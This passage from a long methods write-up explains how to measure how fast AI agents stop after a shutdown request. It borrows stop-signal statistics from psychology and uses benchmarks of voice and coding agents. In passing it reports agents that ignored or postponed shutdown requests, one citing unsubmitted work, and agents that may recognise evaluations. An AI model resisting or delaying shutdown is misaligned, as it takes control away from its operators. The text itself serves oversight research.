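| BayLing-Duplex | 98.8% | 3.05 | 1.55 |
| MiniCPM-o 4.5 | 98.2% | 3.47 | 2.74 |
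| FLM-Audio | 97.3% | 4.13 | 5.46 |
| Raon-SpeechChat | 95.1% | 5.20 | 5.06 |

The success rates are nearly the same, but the longest median stopping time is more than five times the shortest. Dong and colleagues set no deadline for stopping, so a model could finish its sentence and still pass. Judged by success rate alone, Raon-SpeechChat would look almost as good as Moshi.

The median can be misleading too. Moshi has the lowest median, but the middle half of its latencies spans 1.97 seconds, so its 75th percentile must be at least 1.97 seconds, since latency can't be negative. GPT-Realtime-2.1 has a median of 1.61 seconds and a middle half spanning 0.22 seconds, so its 75th percentile is at most 1.83 seconds. Moshi is faster on a typical stop, but GPT-Realtime-2.1 is faster at the point where the slowest quarter begins. Shutdown requires measuring stops much further into the slow tail,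 which neither the median nor the width of the middle half describes.

A model's latency also depends on what it is doing. *M3-DuplexBench* (Fukuda, Ando and colleagues, July 2026) interrupted the same models during casual conversation and during question answering. Moshi's average latency rose from 1.03 seconds in conversation to 2.26 in question answering, while PersonaPlex's fell from 2.06 to 1.28, so the order of the two models reversed. The conversations used recordings of real people and the questions used synthetic speech, so the difference may come partly from the audio. Still, this is the best direct evidence here that an AI system's stop latency can vary with its task.

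Tests that report an average latency should also report a success rate, because the latency doesn't show how often the agent failed to stop. *τ-Voice* (March 2026) reports both. Google's voice agent yielded to 56 percent of interruptions, with a latency of 0.86 seconds, and OpenAI's yielded to all of them, with a latency of 0.42 seconds.

Other researchers set a deadline and count how many stops meet it, but their deadlines differ. *MTR-DuplexBench* (2025) allows two seconds. Grok Voice scored 100 percent in *DuplexAct*, but more than half of its stops in that test would have missed the two-second deadline. *DuplexLedger* (Li, Guan and colleagues, October 2026) allows 0.8 seconds, which Lychee-FD met in 90 percent of interruptions and PersonaPlex in 16 percent. *VoiceChat-TTS* (August 2026) allows 0.32 seconds and compares a model that has learned to stop with software that forces it to be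 silent. Forced silence left much less speech after the interruption, just as Munirathinam's harness left no further actions.

Results from different tests are hard to compare even when they are all in seconds. MiniCPM-o 4.5 had a stop latency of 1.03 seconds in *DuplexLedger* and a median of 3.47 seconds in *DuplexAct*. The tests used different audio and rules for interrupting the model, and either difference could explain the gap.

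*PhysiOmniDuplex-Bench* (November 2026) covers long delays in more detail than the others, reporting the 90th percentile as well as the mean and median. It treats a cancellation signal and actual silence as separate events, and uses the recorded audio to determine whether the model stopped talking.

Timing how long an agent takes to go silent is reasonable if it only talks, but many voice agents now also use tools. In November 2026, Popoca Moran, de Avila-Armenta and colleagues tested agents that negotiate freight prices with a simulated caller (*Latency, Speech Recognition and Turn-Taking in Voice Agents for Spanish Phone Negotiation*). Two of the three systems went quiet at almost every "ok" or "uh-huh" spoken over them, and often took it as an answer to their offer. In 5 of the 30 calls that tested an "ok" on those two systems, the agent went on to register a deal. A test that timed only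 how long the agent took to go silent could have recorded a quick stop in those calls.

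## Planning the trials: when to send stops, in which regimes, and how many

Neither Munirathinam nor Biyani and colleagues sent a stop during a long tool call, when the agent is likely to halt slowly. To measure such cases, a tester has to decide before the first run which regimes to interrupt, and how, when and how many times to send the stop.

### Regimes to interrupt

Different things can delay a stop in each operating regime, so each regime needs its own trials. The harness's log usually shows which regime the agent is in. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, can run a tester's script, called a hook, whenever a given event occurs. The events below come from Anthropic's *Hooks reference*.

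| Regime | What can hold up a stop | Events that mark it in Claude Code |
|---|---|---|
| Generating text | The model is still writing | No tool call is open; ends at `PreToolUse` or `Stop` |
| Waiting for a tool call | The tool runs to its end | `PreToolUse` to `PostToolUse` or `PostToolUseFailure` |
| Running sub-agents | The stop reaches only the parent | `SubagentStart` to `SubagentStop` |
| Waiting for approval | Other actions run alongside the paused one | `PermissionRequest` until somebody answers |
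| Compacting the conversation | The harness may not treat compaction as a run it can abort | `PreCompact` to `PostCompact` |
| Working after compaction | Instructions about stopping may have dropped out | Everything after `PostCompact` |

Regimes can overlap. A parent agent may be writing text while its sub-agent waits for a tool, so the tester should record every regime that applies when they send the stop. In Claude Code, tool events inside a sub-agent carry an `agent_id`, which identifies the agent that made the call.

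Generating text can take minutes. Wu and colleagues report that GPT-OSS averaged more than six minutes per problem on a programming benchmark, running on A100 chips, which are now old. Compaction may matter more than its short duration suggests, because it caused Yue's agent to lose its instruction to ask first. Biyani and colleagues excluded compacted conversations from their sample of developer sessions, so their results don't cover stopping after compaction.

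Waiting for approval can inflate the tool-call durations calculated from the log. `PreToolUse` occurs before the harness asks for permission, so if a 5-second command waits 30 seconds for a person to approve it, the start and end events are 35 seconds apart. The `duration_ms` field excludes the wait and gives 5 seconds. Claude Code also sends a notification when it needs permission, but only after the request has waited about six seconds, so a tester who relied on the notification would miss every approval that took less time.

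Stopping an agent can also remove the evidence of what it was doing. When a user cancels a running tool, Claude Code does not fire the failure event, and pressing Esc cancels any hook that is still running after a tool call. The interrupted call then has a start event and no end event. An analyst who drops incomplete pairs as faulty records will discard the calls that the stops interrupted. Having the test's own tools write a timestamp each time they produce an effect is safer, because the record then doesn't depend on the harness.

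### Stop channels and control runs

The stop channel needs to be chosen as carefully as the regime. In Claude Code, Esc interrupts the turn, while a message sent with Enter joins a queue. Ctrl+Enter can end the turn while a tool is running, but the tool may still finish. In the Cursor code editor, Ctrl+Enter sends a message for the agent to consider "alongside its current work", according to a reply in the forum thread *Cursor's queued message doesn't work well with Codex models*, and an ordinary queued message waits for the turn to end. GitHub's *Steering and queueing* describes two channels in the software kit for its Copilot agent. By default, a message waits until the turn is over. A "steering" message can arrive during the turn, but if the agent has already committed to a tool call, it takes effect only after that call completes.

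A tester should therefore try each channel in each regime. If the channel changes along with something else, the tester can't tell which change affected the results. Biyani and colleagues replaced a tool result with the shutdown request on one benchmark, added the request to a tool result on another, and sent it as a user message in the developer sessions. They caution that differences between the three sets of results can't be attributed to the tasks alone.

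A tester should also use the same wording for every stop request or assign wordings at random, rather than use one wording for text generation and another for tool calls. Non-compliance can vary with the wording. In the developer sessions, it was 2.7 percent when the request was a plain "Stop now, please" and 0.3 percent when the request said that the requesting team had cancelled the task. For the Qwen model, non-compliance with the plain request was 18.2 percent.

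Some runs should have no stop. These control runs show how long the task takes without interruption, which helps the tester avoid mistaking an agent that was about to finish anyway for one that halted quickly. They also supply the go times needed for a race model. Zou and colleagues built their web tasks so that they could compare interrupted and uninterrupted runs of the same task. To measure stop latency, the tester can go further and start both runs from the same saved state. The runs will still diverge, since a model may choose different commands each time, so each state needs more than one control run.

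### Fixed delays and tracking

In the human task, the experimenter also has to choose the stop-signal delay (SSD). They can use a set of fixed delays or a tracking procedure, which adjusts the delay after every stop trial. With tracking, the next stop signal comes later, and is harder to obey, if the person stopped successfully, and comes earlier if they failed. The delay settles around the point where half the stops fail.

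Verbruggen and colleagues recommend tracking for standard experiments because it needs fewer stop trials for a reliable estimate. Many experimenters change the delay in 50-millisecond steps. With much smaller steps, such as 16 milliseconds, a short experiment may end before the delay settles, and with very large steps the procedure is not sensitive enough.

Tracking suits an agent only when the log shows whether an irreversible action happened but not when the agent halted. If a payment goes out 20 seconds after its step begins, the tester could send the first stop at 10 seconds and then adjust the delay by 2 seconds after each stop. That adjustment is about the same proportion of the go time as in tests on people. About half the payments will go through, so the test should use fake ones. Each regime needs its own tracking procedure, because a shared one would settle at a delay that may suit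 none of them.

Fixed delays take more trials than tracking, and badly chosen ones produce only successes or only failures. But they cover the whole step and can include a delay of zero, where failures to stop are a sign of trigger failures. Tracking rarely uses that delay, so Verbruggen and colleagues suggest adding zero-delay trials and reporting them separately.

When the log does record the halt, the tester doesn't need to aim for 50 percent failures and can send stops at random times. Tracking would make the stops unrepresentative of the moments when an operator might intervene, because it sets each delay based on the result of the previous stop.

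### When an agent expects to be stopped

People who expect a stop signal often wait for it and respond more slowly on ordinary trials, which makes stopping look easier and the estimate of the stop-signal reaction time less reliable. Verbruggen and colleagues recommend stop signals on 25 percent of trials, a wide range of delays so that participants can't predict when the signal will come, and an instruction not to wait. Experimenters can also tell adults that slowing down won't help, because the tracking procedure will move the signal later.

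A language model that starts each run with an empty conversation can't remember how often earlier runs ended in a stop, so the 25 percent rule matters less for it. The rule still matters if the agent keeps notes between sessions or the tester sends several stops in one session.

The prompt can create the same expectation in a single run. Biyani and colleagues told their models in advance how to handle a shutdown request, because the signature check required it. An agent with such instructions might work in shorter steps or put off an irreversible action. The tester can check for this by doing some control runs with the stop instructions and some without, and comparing the go times.

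An agent may also realise that it is being tested. Biyani and colleagues had two other models estimate how likely each conversation was to be an evaluation. The benchmark tasks scored 0.92 and 0.97 on average before any shutdown request. The real developer sessions scored 0.43 before the request and 0.79 after it. These scores reflect the judgement of outside models, not what the tested agent believed. Still, they are a reason to use recorded work rather than benchmark tasks, and to send the stop late, when the judges found the sessions harder to recognise as evaluations.

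### A random step or a random moment

Suppose 90 percent of an agent's steps last 2 seconds and 10 percent last 120 seconds. A tester who picks a step at random and sends a stop during it will hit a long step 10 percent of the time, but sending the stop at a random moment raises that to 87 percent. This is because in 100 steps, the 10 long ones take 1,200 seconds and the 90 short ones take 180.

*Random Incidence*, a section of a textbook on city services, states the general rule for someone who reaches a bus stop at a random time. The chance of arriving in a gap of a given length between buses is proportional to how common such gaps are multiplied by how long they last. Lecture notes from USC Dornsife (2023) call the result a size-biased distribution and give the example that a light bulb burning now has a longer expected lifetime than a typical bulb.

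Tests of agents have mostly chosen when to send a stop by step rather than by elapsed time. Biyani and colleagues counted positions in messages, so a two-second search and a two-minute test suite were equally likely to be selected. This is a sensible way to study whether a model complies at different stages of a task, but it would badly understate how often an operator who sends a stop has to wait for a long tool call.

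Sampling by time is tricky because nobody knows in advance how long a run will last. One way is to choose the stop time uniformly at random before the run starts, between zero and a limit longer than any run. If the run ends first, the agent gets no stop. The stops that are sent are spread evenly over the agent's working time. This is inefficient, since two thirds of runs will end before their stop is due if runs average 20 minutes and the limit is an hour. Those runs can't simply replace the planned controls, because short runs are more likely to end before their stop and so are overrepresented among them.

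Stops in real emergencies may follow neither pattern. An operator watching the screen may step in when a destructive command appears, and a monitor that checks each tool result will raise its alarm just after a call returns. A spending alarm is more likely to go off during a long job on rented computers. *Random Incidence* requires that the arrival time not depend on what the process has been doing, but in all three cases it does. The tester can deal with this by collecting enough trials in every regime and choosing the weights afterwards. The choice of weights can change the percentiles a great deal.

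### How long an uninterruptible call has left

Some tool calls can't be interrupted, so a stop has to wait for the call to end. The average wait is half the average call length only if all calls have the same length.

MIT OpenCourseWare's *The last(?) renewal* (2011) derives the correct average from a graph with clock time on the horizontal axis and the time left in the current call on the vertical axis. When a call of length X begins, the time left is X. It falls by one second every second until it reaches zero, and then the next call begins. Each call forms a right-angled triangle with width and height X, so its area is X²/2.

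The average wait for a stop sent at a random moment is the average height of this graph, which is its total area divided by its total width. Over many calls, the area per call averages E[X²]/2, where E[X²] is the mean of the squared lengths. The width per call averages E[X], the mean length. So

mean wait = E[X²] / (2 E[X])

If half the calls last 10 seconds and half last 110, the mean length is 60 seconds. The squared lengths are 100 and 12,100, which average 6,100. Dividing that by twice the mean length gives a mean wait of 6,100/120, or 50.8 seconds, whereas half the mean length is only 30 seconds.

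Treating the two call lengths separately gives the same answer. A random moment falls in a 110-second call 110 times out of 120, and the wait then averages 55 seconds. The other 10 times it falls in a 10-second call, and the wait averages 5 seconds.

The same formula can be written as half the mean gap length, plus the variance divided by twice the mean. *Random Incidence* uses this form to show that the average wait is shortest, at half the mean, when all gaps are equal. When the standard deviation equals the mean, the average wait equals the average gap.

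If no step can be interrupted, the agent with 2-second and 120-second steps has an average delay of 52 seconds before a stop sent at a random moment takes effect. That is more than seven times the 6.9-second average for stops sent during randomly chosen steps. Both figures are correct for the way the stops were sampled.

Rare long calls can dominate the mean wait. If 999 calls in 1,000 take 10 seconds and one takes two hours, the mean call lasts 17 seconds, but the mean wait after a stop sent at a random time is 25 minutes. A tester who timed only 100 calls would have a 90 percent chance of missing the two-hour call, and would then estimate the mean wait at 5 seconds.

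The formula covers only stops that arrive during a call. If the agent spends half its time writing text and halts at once during that time, the mean wait over all stops is half as long. Individual waits can also exceed the mean. With the 10-second and 110-second calls, the wait is longer than a minute for 42 percent of stops that arrive during a call.

### Losing the slow cases by waiting for them

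A test script can miss slow stops even when its schedule is right. Software engineers encounter the same problem when they measure how fast servers respond. A typical script sends a request and waits for the answer before sending the next. While the server is stuck, the script is still waiting, so it sends nothing during the period when every request would have been slow. Tene (2015) calls this coordinated omission in *How NOT to Measure Latency*.

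Tene's example is a server that can handle 100 requests a second. It answers each request in a millisecond for 100 seconds, then freezes for 100 seconds. Requests that arrive during the freeze wait between almost zero and 100 seconds, so the average wait over the whole period is about 25 seconds. But the script records 10,000 answers of one millisecond and one of 100 seconds, which average about 11 milliseconds. It also reports a 75th percentile of one millisecond, when the true value is 50 seconds.

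The error can even make an improvement look like a fault. If engineers repaired the server to answer in 5 milliseconds during the second period instead of freezing, the script would report a 99.99th percentile of 5 milliseconds, up from the one millisecond it reported when the server froze.

A service that passes stop commands to thousands of agents is much like Tene's server, and a tester who sends it one stop at a time will make the same mistake. Sending the missed stops in a burst after the service recovers makes the error worse, because it adds thousands of quick results where there should have been slow ones.

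The same error can occur in a different form when testing a single agent. Suppose the script sends stops over the same connection that runs the agent's tools, so it can't send one while a tool is running. If a stop is due 10 seconds into a 120-second call, the script sends it only when the call returns. The agent halts a second later, and the logged latency is 1 second instead of 111. Every stop in the test therefore arrives between steps, and the tester never sees a long wait. Long waits also go missing from the results if the script skips stops when the agent is "busy", or if an analyst discards runs that hit a time limit.

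The remedy is to set the stop times before the run and send the stops from a separate program that doesn't wait for the agent. If a stop still goes out late, the tester should start the clock at the time it was due. If a run reaches the time limit, it stays in the data, recorded as one where the agent had not halted by then.

### How many trials

Verbruggen and colleagues recommend at least 50 stop trials per person for comparing groups of people, and found that 25 rarely gave reliable estimates. Those numbers are for estimating a typical latency, and claims about the slow tail need many more trials.

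Suppose an operator wants to be confident that fewer than 1 percent of stops take longer than some limit, such as a minute. If the true rate were exactly 1 percent, n independent trials would all stay within the limit with probability 0.99^n, which first falls below 5 percent at n = 299. So 299 stops with none over the limit support the claim at 95 percent confidence. A run that never halts counts as over the limit.

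The same calculation for 0.1 percent gives 2,995 trials. An operator with many agents needs this stricter figure. Tene points out that a user whose session involves 200 requests has an 18 percent chance of having at least one slower than the 99.9th percentile. An operator who shuts down 200 agents at once has the same chance of at least one stop that slow, provided the delays are independent.

Small tests leave wide uncertainty even when every result is the same. In Munirathinam's cross-vendor experiment, GPT-4o-mini stopped in 0 of 20 runs, which gives a 95 percent interval of 0 to 17 percent for its true stopping rate. Gemini stopped in 16 of 20, which gives an interval of 56 to 94 percent.

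If even one of the 299 stops is slow, the test no longer supports the claim. A tester who wants to allow for one slow stop should plan 473 trials from the start. Extending the test to 473 only after seeing one slow stop in the first 299 gives the agent a second chance to pass, which lowers the real confidence to about 92 percent.

The 299 trials must also include enough stops in each regime. If the agent with 2-second and 120-second steps gets its stops at random steps, only about 30 of the 299 will fall in long steps. Even if none of those 30 stops is slow, the rate of slow stops during long steps could be as high as 9.5 percent, at 95 percent confidence. The overall rate in the trials could still be below 1 percent, because long steps make up only a tenth of the sample. But if real emergencies are equally likely at any moment, 87 percent of stops will come during long steps, and about 8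 percent of all stops could exceed the limit.

A tester needs 299 trials per stop channel in each of the table's six regimes, or 1,794 per channel, to support the 1 percent claim in every regime. Sending stops at random times would take far too long to fill the rare regimes. If the agent spends 1 percent of its time compacting, the tester would have to send about 30,000 stops to get 299 during compaction. It is quicker to trigger each stop a random delay after the regime starts. In Claude Code, a `PreCompact` hook can start the timer for that delay, as long as the timer runs in the background and doesn't hold up compaction.

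Repeating the same few tasks does not produce independent trials. If one task always calls the same slow tool, its thirtieth run adds little information to the first. Biyani and colleagues handled this by keeping all of a task's responses together as one unit when they calculated their uncertainty. They also warn that their method can give an interval of zero width when no failures occur, which doesn't mean that the risk is zero. In the worst case, where every run of a task turns out the same way, 300 trials on 10 tasks contain no more information than 10 trials. Even if the agent stops within the limit on all 10 tasks, its slow-stop rate could be as high as 26 percent.

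## Inferring stop latency from failed stops

A tester who has a log of the agent's last effect can time the stop directly, but someone outside the system may not have that log. Suppose a company uses an agent that runs on a vendor's servers. The company knows when each step began because it sends the request that starts the step, and its own database shows whether and when the agent wrote a record. After a successful stop, no record appears, so the company has no event to time. It can still estimate the stop latency from the share of stops that fail.

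### From a share of failures to a number of seconds

Assume for now that the stop latency is always the same, L seconds. The tester sends the stop d seconds after the step begins, where d is the stop-signal delay (SSD), so the stop takes effect at d + L. The write still happens if its go time, the time from the start of the step to the write, is shorter than that. The share of failed stops, p, is therefore the probability that a go time is below d + L:

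p = P(go time < d + L)

The tester can measure p from the runs with a stop and the go times from runs without one. That leaves L as the only unknown. If Q(p) is the time by which a share p of ordinary writes have happened, then d + L must equal Q(p), and

L = Q(p) − d

This is the integration method. Its name comes from the version in *The Stop-Signal Paradigm* (Matzke, Verbruggen and Logan, 2018), where p is an integral, the area under the curve of go times up to the moment the stop process finishes.

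Suppose an agent's irreversible writes fall evenly between 0 and 10 seconds after a step begins. The tester sends stops at 3 seconds, and 40 percent of the writes happen. In runs without a stop, 40 percent of the writes have happened by 4 seconds. The stop therefore took effect at 4 seconds, and the latency is 4 − 3 = 1 second.

Most of those failures were unavoidable, because 30 percent of writes happen in the first three seconds, before anyone sends a stop. The tester still has to count them, because p includes every write up to d + L. Verbruggen and colleagues also count key presses that come before the stop signal.

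With real data, the tester sorts the ordinary go times from fastest to slowest and picks the one whose position matches the share of failed stops. If there are 200 go times and 45 percent of stops fail, that is the 90th fastest. If a tracking procedure varied the SSD, the tester uses the overall share of failures to find the go time and subtracts the mean SSD from it.

The estimate can be very imprecise. If the 40 percent came from only 50 stops, its 95 percent interval runs from about 26 to 54 percent. Those percentiles of the go times are 2.6 and 5.4 seconds, so the interval for the latency runs from below zero to 2.4 seconds. Narrowing it to 0.2 seconds either side of the estimate would take about 2,300 stops. Because the writes are spread over 10 seconds, an error of one percentage point in p shifts the estimate by 0.1 seconds. If they were spread over only 2 seconds, the same number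 of stops would give an interval one fifth as wide. A tester who can choose the step should therefore use one whose write comes at a predictable time.

Stop latency also varies in practice, which makes the estimate depend on when the stops are sent. Suppose half the stops take 0.5 seconds and half take 1.5, for a mean of 1 second. Stops sent at 3 seconds take effect at 3.5 or 4.5 seconds, so 35 or 45 percent of writes get through. The overall share is 40 percent, which correctly gives a mean of 1 second. Stops sent at 9 seconds take effect at 9.5 or 10.5 seconds, so 95 or 100 percent of writes get through. The overall share is 97.5 percent, which gives an estimate of only 0.75 seconds.

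The estimate is too low because the slower stops take effect after the last possible write, so they all fail, and they would still fail if they took a minute instead of 1.5 seconds. Matzke and colleagues describe and explain the same decline in people, whose estimated stop-signal reaction time (SSRT) gets shorter as the SSD gets longer. Researchers who use fixed delays usually average the estimates across those delays. For shutdown, a tester should be wary of any estimate that relies on late stops, because it can hide very slow ones.

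### The mean method and skewed go times

With tracking, about half the stops fail, and many psychologists use the simpler mean method, which subtracts the mean stop-signal delay (SSD) from the mean go time. In the example, tracking would settle at an SSD of 4 seconds, because the stop would then take effect at 5 seconds, when half the writes have happened. The mean go time is also 5 seconds, so the mean method gives the correct latency of 5 − 4 = 1 second.

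The mean method's estimate is correct only because the mean go time equals the median, the time by which half the writes have happened. Go times are usually skewed, with a few much longer than the rest. Suppose 90 percent of the writes fall evenly between 0 and 10 seconds, and the other 10 percent need a retry and take 60 seconds. The median is about 5.6 seconds and the mean is 10.5. If the latency is still 1 second, tracking settles at about 4.6 seconds. The mean method then gives a latency of 5.9 seconds, while the integration method still gives 1 second.

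The theory behind the mean method is sound, but it requires the mean of the whole curve that relates failures to delay. Tracking finds only the midpoint of that curve, which equals the mean only when the curve is symmetrical.

Verbruggen, Chambers and Logan (2013), in *Fictitious Inhibitory Differences*, measured the bias by simulating 900 people with known stopping times, which averaged about 210 milliseconds. The mean method overestimated those times by an average of 23 milliseconds, and the integration method underestimated them by an average of 6. Verbruggen and colleagues recommended abandoning the mean method, but six years later it was still the most popular method used with tracking.

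The errors are "fictitious differences" because two groups who stop equally fast can get different estimates if one group's go times are more skewed. Similarly, an agent that occasionally retries a write could seem slower to stop than one that never does, even if both halt in one second.

### The consensus rules, applied to an agent

The 2019 consensus guide by Verbruggen and colleagues recommends the integration method and gives several rules for using it. Most of these rules apply to agents with small changes.

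One rule is to keep ordinary trials on which the person never responds, and to give them the longest reaction time. The agent's equivalent is a control run in which the write never happens, perhaps because the agent decided that it was unnecessary. Suppose 20 of 100 control runs contain no write, and the writes in the other 80 are spread evenly between 0 and 10 seconds. If the stop comes at 3 seconds and the latency is 1 second, writes due before 4 seconds still happen, so 32 percent of the runs with a stop will contain a write. If the tester drops the 20 control runs without a write, the 32nd percentile of the remaining go times is 3.2 seconds, and the estimated latency is 0.2 seconds. If the tester keeps them at the end of the list, the 32nd of the 100 go times is 4 seconds, which gives the correct latency of 1 second.

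The tester should also keep runs in which the agent wrote the wrong thing, such as a payment to the wrong account, because the stop still failed to prevent a payment. Verbruggen and colleagues likewise include presses of the wrong key, because what matters is whether the person responded at all.

The guide's minimum of 50 stop trials assumes few missing responses and only mild skew, and Verbruggen and colleagues warn that 50 may be too few for a reliable estimate of one person's latency. Estimating the latency of one particular agent has the same problem, as the very wide interval from 50 stops in the example shows.

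Another rule is not to estimate an individual's SSRT if fewer than 25 percent or more than 75 percent of their stops fail. For the example agent, that means sending stops between 1.5 and 6.5 seconds after the step begins. The rule would have excluded the misleading estimate from stops sent at 9 seconds. Researchers should set such limits before collecting data, so they can't choose limits that give the answer they want.

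The last check compares reaction times on failed stops with those on ordinary trials. Reaction times on failed stops should be shorter on average, because only fast responses finish before the stop process. In the example, the writes that get through take 0 to 4 seconds and average 2, while ordinary writes average 5. If failed stops are slower than ordinary trials, the race model does not describe the data, and the guide says not to estimate an SSRT. The tester should make this comparison separately for each agent and each condition.

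### Checking the inference against muscle activity

Researchers can test the race model's estimate in people by recording muscle activity. In *Temporal cascade of frontal, motor and muscle processes underlying human action-stopping*, Jana, Hannah and colleagues (2020) placed electrodes over the muscles that move the index and little fingers. On about half of the successful stops, the muscle became active and then subsided without the key going down. On these trials, researchers can directly measure the time from the stop signal to when the muscle activity starts to fall.

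Across 42 participants, the muscle began to stop after an average of 147 milliseconds, while the SSRT inferred from key presses averaged 207 milliseconds. The two measures had a correlation of 0.62, so the SSRT ranked people fairly well, but it overestimated the muscle's stopping time by an average of 60 milliseconds.

Most of that gap came from using different end events. Once muscle activity passes a certain level, the finger will press the key whatever happens next, and an SSRT based on key presses includes the time this takes. Jana and colleagues recalculated the SSRT using the start of muscle activity as the response and counting the partial bursts as failed stops. The result was 157 milliseconds, and the remaining difference of 10 milliseconds between the two methods could be due to chance.

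An outsider who times an agent will usually have the same problem. Suppose the company's database shows each write half a second after the agent irrevocably commits it. Ordinary writes then appear between 0.5 and 10.5 seconds, and 40 percent of them appear by 4.5 seconds. If the tester sends the stop at 3 seconds and 40 percent of stops fail, the estimated latency is 1.5 seconds, although the agent can commit writes for only 1 second after the stop. The tester should subtract the display delay if they know it, or at least report that the estimate includes it.

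The inference also works better for people than for the example agent. In the study by Jana and colleagues, go times had a standard deviation of 94 milliseconds, less than half the SSRT. The agent's go times have a standard deviation of 2.9 seconds, nearly three times its latency, so small errors in the share of failures affect the latency estimate much more.

Muscle recordings are incomplete too, because they can't time every successful stop. Raud, Thunberg and colleagues (2022), in *Partial response electromyography as a marker of action stopping*, found a similar ordering in 46 adults, with muscle activity starting to fall at 165 milliseconds and an SSRT of 199 milliseconds. But only 23 percent of successful stops produced a burst they could time, compared with about 60 percent when they ran the same analysis on data from Jana and colleagues. On the remaining stops, the go process never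 visibly reached the muscle. According to a review by Weber, Kemp and Hinder (2026), *Has stopping stopped making sense?*, it is unclear whether leaving those stops out biases the result.

This check works better with agents. A tester who can run the same agent in a test installation with full logs can estimate the latency from the writes alone, as an outsider would, and compare the estimate with the logged times. If the two agree, the tester has some reason to trust the inference where logs are unavailable.

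Weber and colleagues also describe a study in which the SSRT and the muscle measure each agreed well between two halves of the same session but were not stable from one session to the next. An agent's latency may also change between sessions, for instance if the vendor's servers are busier, so a tester comparing two agents should alternate between them in one session.

### When the stop signal changes the action it is racing

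The integration method uses trials without a stop signal to estimate how the go process would have run on trials with one. This is valid only if the signal does not change the speed of the go process, an assumption called context independence. The standard race model also assumes stochastic independence, meaning that trials with a slow go process are no more likely than others to have a slow stop process.

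In *Severe violations of independence in response inhibition tasks*, Bissett, Jones and colleagues (2021) tested context independence on 860,568 trials from 675 people in 25 experimental conditions. They compared the reaction time on each failed stop with that on the ordinary trial just before it, so that gradual changes over the session would not affect the result. Under the race model, failed stops should be faster than ordinary responses, and the gap should be widest at short delays, when only the fastest responses can finish before the stop takes effect.

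They found the opposite at delays under 200 milliseconds, where failed stops were slower on average than ordinary responses. At longer delays this seldom happened. The effect was statistically significant across all 25 conditions combined, but in only 6 of them when analysed separately, partly because few stops fail at such short delays.

The size of the effect varied with the task. In one set of online tests, failed stops were 36 milliseconds slower than ordinary responses when people had to stop every response, and 69 milliseconds slower when they had to stop only certain ones. In some laboratory conditions, failed stops were still slightly faster. The slowdowns are small compared with a typical reaction time, but under the independent race model, failed stops can't be slower at all.

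Delays of 200 milliseconds or less are also common, making up 53 percent of stop trials in the data that Bissett and colleagues analysed. When they removed the delays under 200 milliseconds, the estimated SSRT became significantly shorter in 24 of the 25 conditions. The slow failed stops are better evidence than this result, because SSRT estimates fall at longer delays whenever stopping times vary, even if the go process is unaffected.

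Other researchers have disputed how general the problem is. In *Proactively Adjusting Stopping*, Doekemeijer, Dewulf and colleagues (2023) found no violations in two experiments with 41 and 46 participants, using four checks that included Bissett and colleagues' method. They suggest that the difficulty of the go task may explain the difference. Their participants pressed the arrow key that matched an arrow on the screen, while many participants in the earlier data had to remember which key went with which shape.

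Some later evidence fits that explanation. In *The Difficulty in Numerical Computation Impacts Motor Decisions in a Stop‐Signal Task* (2026), where people compared numbers, failed stops were significantly faster than ordinary responses only for the easiest comparisons. But difficulty is unlikely to be the full explanation. *OSARI, an Open-Source Anticipated Response Inhibition Task* (2021) lists seven earlier studies that found violations and twelve that did not, and says the reason for the disagreement is unknown.

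In *Towards Dependent Race Models for the Stop-Signal Paradigm*, Colonius, Jahansa and colleagues (2023) proved that a race model can produce the same pattern of slow responses even if the stop signal has no effect on the go process, provided that the durations of the stop and go processes are related in certain ways. Reaction times alone may therefore not show which assumption has failed.

If the problem affects only short delays, researchers can leave those delays out. Bissett and colleagues also simulated a stop process that is sometimes too weak to prevent a response but still slows it. Dropping the short delays would not fix this, because it could happen at any delay, though it would be easiest to see at short ones, where the weak process has longer to act. The muscle recordings give this idea some support. Raud and colleagues found smaller bursts of muscle activity on failed stops than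 on ordinary trials, with an average delay of 348 milliseconds, so the signal may affect an action it fails to prevent even when it comes fairly late.

### How a stop message could change an agent's step

An agent's model may read the stop message while it is still deciding what to do next, so the message could easily change when the write happens. The agent might hurry to submit finished work before it is stopped. Biyani and colleagues saw Kimi K3 postpone a shutdown because its finished work was still unsubmitted, and another agent might respond to the same concern by submitting at once. Or the agent might slow down, because the harness needs another model call to handle the message or because the model checks whether the message is genuine before continuing.

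Either change would distort the estimate. For the agent whose writes fall evenly between 0 and 10 seconds, a stop sent at 3 seconds that takes effect at 4 should let 40 percent of writes happen. If the message makes the agent hurry, so that writes due between 4 and 5 seconds happen just before 4, then 50 percent happen instead. The method then gives a latency of 5 − 3 = 2 seconds, twice the true value.

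Suppose instead that the message delays every remaining write by half a second. Writes due between 3.5 and 4 seconds are now late enough to be stopped, so only 35 percent of writes happen. The estimated latency is 3.5 − 3 = 0.5 seconds, half the true value.

The consensus guide's check would miss both errors because it detects only violations large enough to make failed stops slower than ordinary trials. The writes that get through average 2.4 seconds when the agent hurries and 1.8 seconds when it slows down, both well below the ordinary average of 5 seconds.

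A tester who knows when each write happened can use a more sensitive test. The tester plots the share of runs in which the write has happened by each moment, with one curve for runs with a stop (the stop curve) and one for runs without. If the message does not affect the step, the two curves are the same until the stop takes effect, and then the stop curve goes flat. If the agent hurries, the stop curve rises above the other just before 4 seconds. If the agent slows down, the stop curve goes flat at 3 seconds and rises again at 3.5. With 300 stops, about 15 writes would normally fall in that half second, so the gap would be easy to see. In both cases the last writes come about 1 second after the stop, which is the true latency. When latency varies, the curves separate gradually, and the spread is harder to estimate.

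The control runs also need the same instructions as the runs with a stop, because expecting a stop can change the go times. In the first experiment by Doekemeijer and colleagues, people took 500 milliseconds to respond on ordinary trials when they expected a stop signal on half the trials, compared with 427 milliseconds when they expected one on a fifth. Their SSRT was also 11 milliseconds shorter when they expected more stop signals.

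Stochastic independence can fail too. If the agent's computer is overloaded, both the write and the stop may take longer, so the two times may be correlated even if the message has no effect on the step. The tester could check for this by recording how busy the machine was on each run.

Context independence is most plausible when a tool that is already running carries out the irreversible action. A payment script with no access to the conversation can't speed up or slow down in response to a stop message, so its ordinary go times are a good guide to when it would have acted. If the model itself decides when to act, the tester should compare the curves before relying on the estimate.

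## Estimating the whole distribution, including stops that never take effect

The integration method gives one typical latency, and two agents with the same typical latency can differ greatly in their slowest stops. Suppose both take 5 seconds on average. The first needs about 4 seconds for every stop, plus a random extra delay that averages 1 second. The second needs about 2 seconds, plus an extra delay that averages 3. If short extra delays are common and long ones increasingly rare, 1 percent of the first agent's stops take more than 8.7 seconds, and 1 percent of the second's take more than 15.9. The first agent would miss a 10-second deadline on 0.3 percent of stops, and the second on 7 percent.

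### Comparing the writes that get through

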